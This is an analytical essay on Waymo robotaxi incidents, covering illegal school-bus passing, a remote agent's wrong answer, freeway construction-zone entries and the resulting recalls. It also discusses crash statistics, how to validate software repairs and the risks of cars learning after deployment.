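Waymo traced the behaviour to an interaction between two software features, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). An existing feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software sometimes classed a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

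The cars received 12 citations for this between 25 September and 14 November, and nobody was hit. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. A first stage of 100,000 miles would have had about an 8 per cent chance of producing a citation. The rate of incidents was higher, because not every incident led to a citation. Waymo found the earliest known case through its own monitoring. In that case, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed the bus.

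Waymo installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November, the Austin school district complained that five more violations had occurred since Waymo's letter of 5 November, though some of those cars may not have had the new software yet. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the start and end of the school day, a temporary operating limit that would have removed most of the risk. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused and, when it announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, said it believed the correction was sufficient.

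In early December the district helped Waymo test its cars with real buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a four-hour session in a district car park with two Waymo cars and seven buses from different manufacturers. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, said the cars committed another two or three violations afterwards.

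A session like that can reveal only frequent faults. Even if each car had passed a test every two minutes, 240 successes would only have put an upper bound of about 1.25 per cent on the failure rate, by the rule of three. A bus in a car park also lacks the surrounding traffic that might cause a car's software to register that the car is in the way.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car broke the law in Austin for a different reason. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. It then sent a remote agent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers passed the same bus. There was no crash, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

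The mistake shows why the software should not always act on a remote answer. Waiting for a school bus takes a minute or two, while passing it can kill a child. The software could treat "No" as insufficient whenever its own sensors indicate a stop arm. It could also ask a second person, although two people looking at the same poor picture may make the same mistake.

By mid-January the district had counted 24 Waymo violations. The district's cameras record just over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, but comparing the rates would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. Hafezizadeh also said that some of the cars had not stopped at all, whereas Waymo's explanation covers only cars that were already stopping or stationary.

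On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's software fix for school bus incidents was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential, and opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

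### Closed freeway lanes

Freeway roadworks led to two rounds of recalls in 2026. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo says the software in the Bay Area cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

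Waymo restricted freeway driving after both groups of incidents, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote help available to cars that entered a construction zone. It started installing the software on 16 June and began to reopen freeways nine days later.

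More Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) adds that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

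California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere, having offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Trips on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

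On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and has no final remedy yet. The other concerns police and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November.

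The number of incidents can't show whether the June update helped. Waymo's June filing describes 13 entries over about five weeks, and the November recall describes 11 over a similar period, but neither gives the number of freeway miles driven or closures encountered. The entries also came in groups, with all 13 of the earlier ones on only three days, because cars with the same software were reaching the same cones. One shared fault affected many machines at once, as with the solar inverters in Texas.

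### Where the failures arose

Separating perception, decisions, human help and scale shows which safeguard might have prevented each incident.

| Event | Perception | Decision | Human help | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | Appears to have worked | Cautious, with requests for confirmation | Answers came late | Too many requests at once, and cars blocked each other |
| Flood | Detected the water | Slowed but did not stop | Not mentioned | One reported car |
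| School buses, autumn 2025 | Detected the bus, by Waymo's account | Drove on to avoid blocking the bus | Not mentioned | One release affected the whole fleet |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Car asked whether the signals were active | Followed the agent's answer | Answer was wrong | One car |
| Closed lanes, spring 2026 | Missed signs in Phoenix, and perhaps the construction zones in the Bay Area | May have given other hazards too much priority | Waymo expanded it afterwards | Up to seven cars in one day |

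A detector of unfamiliar conditions would probably have helped little in several of these cases. The car in the flood had already detected the danger, and the cars that passed school buses in autumn 2025 had recognised the buses, which were familiar vehicles. A detector might have helped with some of the freeway closures, if it could distinguish an unusual arrangement of cones from the many harmless ones.

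None of the incidents is evidence of a fault in Waymo's simulator. The recall filings don't state what the company simulated, which simulated tests the software passed or how those tests compared with real ones. The school-bus filing mentions "successful validation" of the correction without describing it. Even with a good simulator, engineers could have missed the failure by never running the scenario or by setting the pass mark too low. They may also have simulated a school bus correctly but left out the remote agent.

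### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's overall crash record looks much better than these incidents might suggest. Potter reports that the company claims its driverless cars have 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes and 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Human drivers nationally have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or about 154 per 200 million. An 82 per cent reduction would leave about 28. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of 28 is about 19 to 40, so the reduction would be between 74 and 88 per cent. These numbers only illustrate the size of the sampling error, because Waymo uses its own benchmark.

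The choice of benchmark matters more, because robotaxis drive mostly in cities and only within their operating limits, so a fair comparison needs human drivers on similar roads in similar conditions. Waymo says its benchmarks are statistically comparable. If the true human crash rate were half of Waymo's benchmark, the reduction in injury-causing crashes would be 64 per cent instead of 82. The benchmark would have to be more than five times the true rate for the advantage to disappear, so it is reasonable to believe that the cars cause fewer injuries on the roads where they mostly drive. Deaths are too rare to support a similar conclusion yet.

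The DMV's decision to ban the cars from freeways is compatible with this record. Waymo's figures are averages over all its driving, while the DMV was concerned about construction workers on freeways. The 11 autumn entries into closed lanes caused no collisions, so they don't appear in the crash statistics. But even if the entries were independent, 11 without a collision would be compatible with up to a 24 per cent chance of a collision in each.

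Crash statistics also don't show whether a particular crash was avoidable. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA says the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle during drop-off hours, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, since a careful driver might slow down in such a place before any child appears.

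Smith wants Waymo to explain more about its incidents, including what happened, what the company does not yet know, and how it will reduce the risk of similar ones. Such accounts would help outsiders more than another overall average, because they would show whether a problem comes from perception, decisions or human help.

### Checking a repair

After an incident, engineers recreate it in simulation, change the software and run the scene again. If the car behaves correctly, they have shown that the new software can handle that scene. But this test has the same weakness as testing a network on its training data, because the engineers designed the repair using the same events.

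The school-bus correction illustrates the risk. It addressed cars that drove on because their software classified them as blocking the bus. Replaying the 12 cited incidents would not have tested what happens when a remote agent gives a wrong answer, which led a car to pass a bus two months later. NHTSA has not established what caused the other incidents after the correction, so it isn't clear whether the original fault remains.

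Engineers can make the test harder by withholding some incidents from the repair work and using them only at the end. They can also write down the suspected mechanism and look for other situations where it would operate. If a car drives on because its software classifies it as blocking a priority vehicle, it might do the same with a fire engine or a tram. Similarly, the DMV's conditions for reopening freeways require Waymo to show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, not only the closures they have already entered.

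If, for example, the old software entered one in every 1,000 closures it met, the developer then needs about 30,000 new, independent closures without an entry to show with 95 per cent confidence that the new version is ten times better. Simulation can supply the variety, but only if paired runs have shown that the simulated cones and signs produce the right decisions. A trained driver can supervise the real tests. The events behind the November recall began 14 weeks after freeway driving resumed, so a week or two without such events would have been poor evidence that the June repair had worked.

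### Learning after deployment

Updates are necessary because roads change and developers keep finding faults. It is harder to decide whether each car should learn by itself as it drives. The car would adapt faster, but it would no longer run the software that engineers had tested, and the software could come to differ across thousands of cars.

Cars could also learn to do dangerous things that rarely cause harm. Suppose that passing a stopped school bus saves a minute every time but hurts a child once in 10,000 times. A car that learned from its own results would almost always find that passing was the better choice. Copying other drivers would not help either, since five of them passed the bus in Austin on 12 January. A detector that kept learning could start treating closed lanes as normal after the car had driven through a few without a crash.

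For safety-critical decisions, it is better to keep the policy fixed between releases. Engineers can still use the fleet's recordings to train a new version, test it on old and new hazards and release it in stages. This process does not prevent every mistake, since the school-bus fault arrived in a centrally managed release, but it allowed Waymo to identify that release and replace it in every car. A car can safely adjust a few quantities by itself, such as its estimate of tyre grip, if engineers have tested the policy across the whole range of possible estimates.
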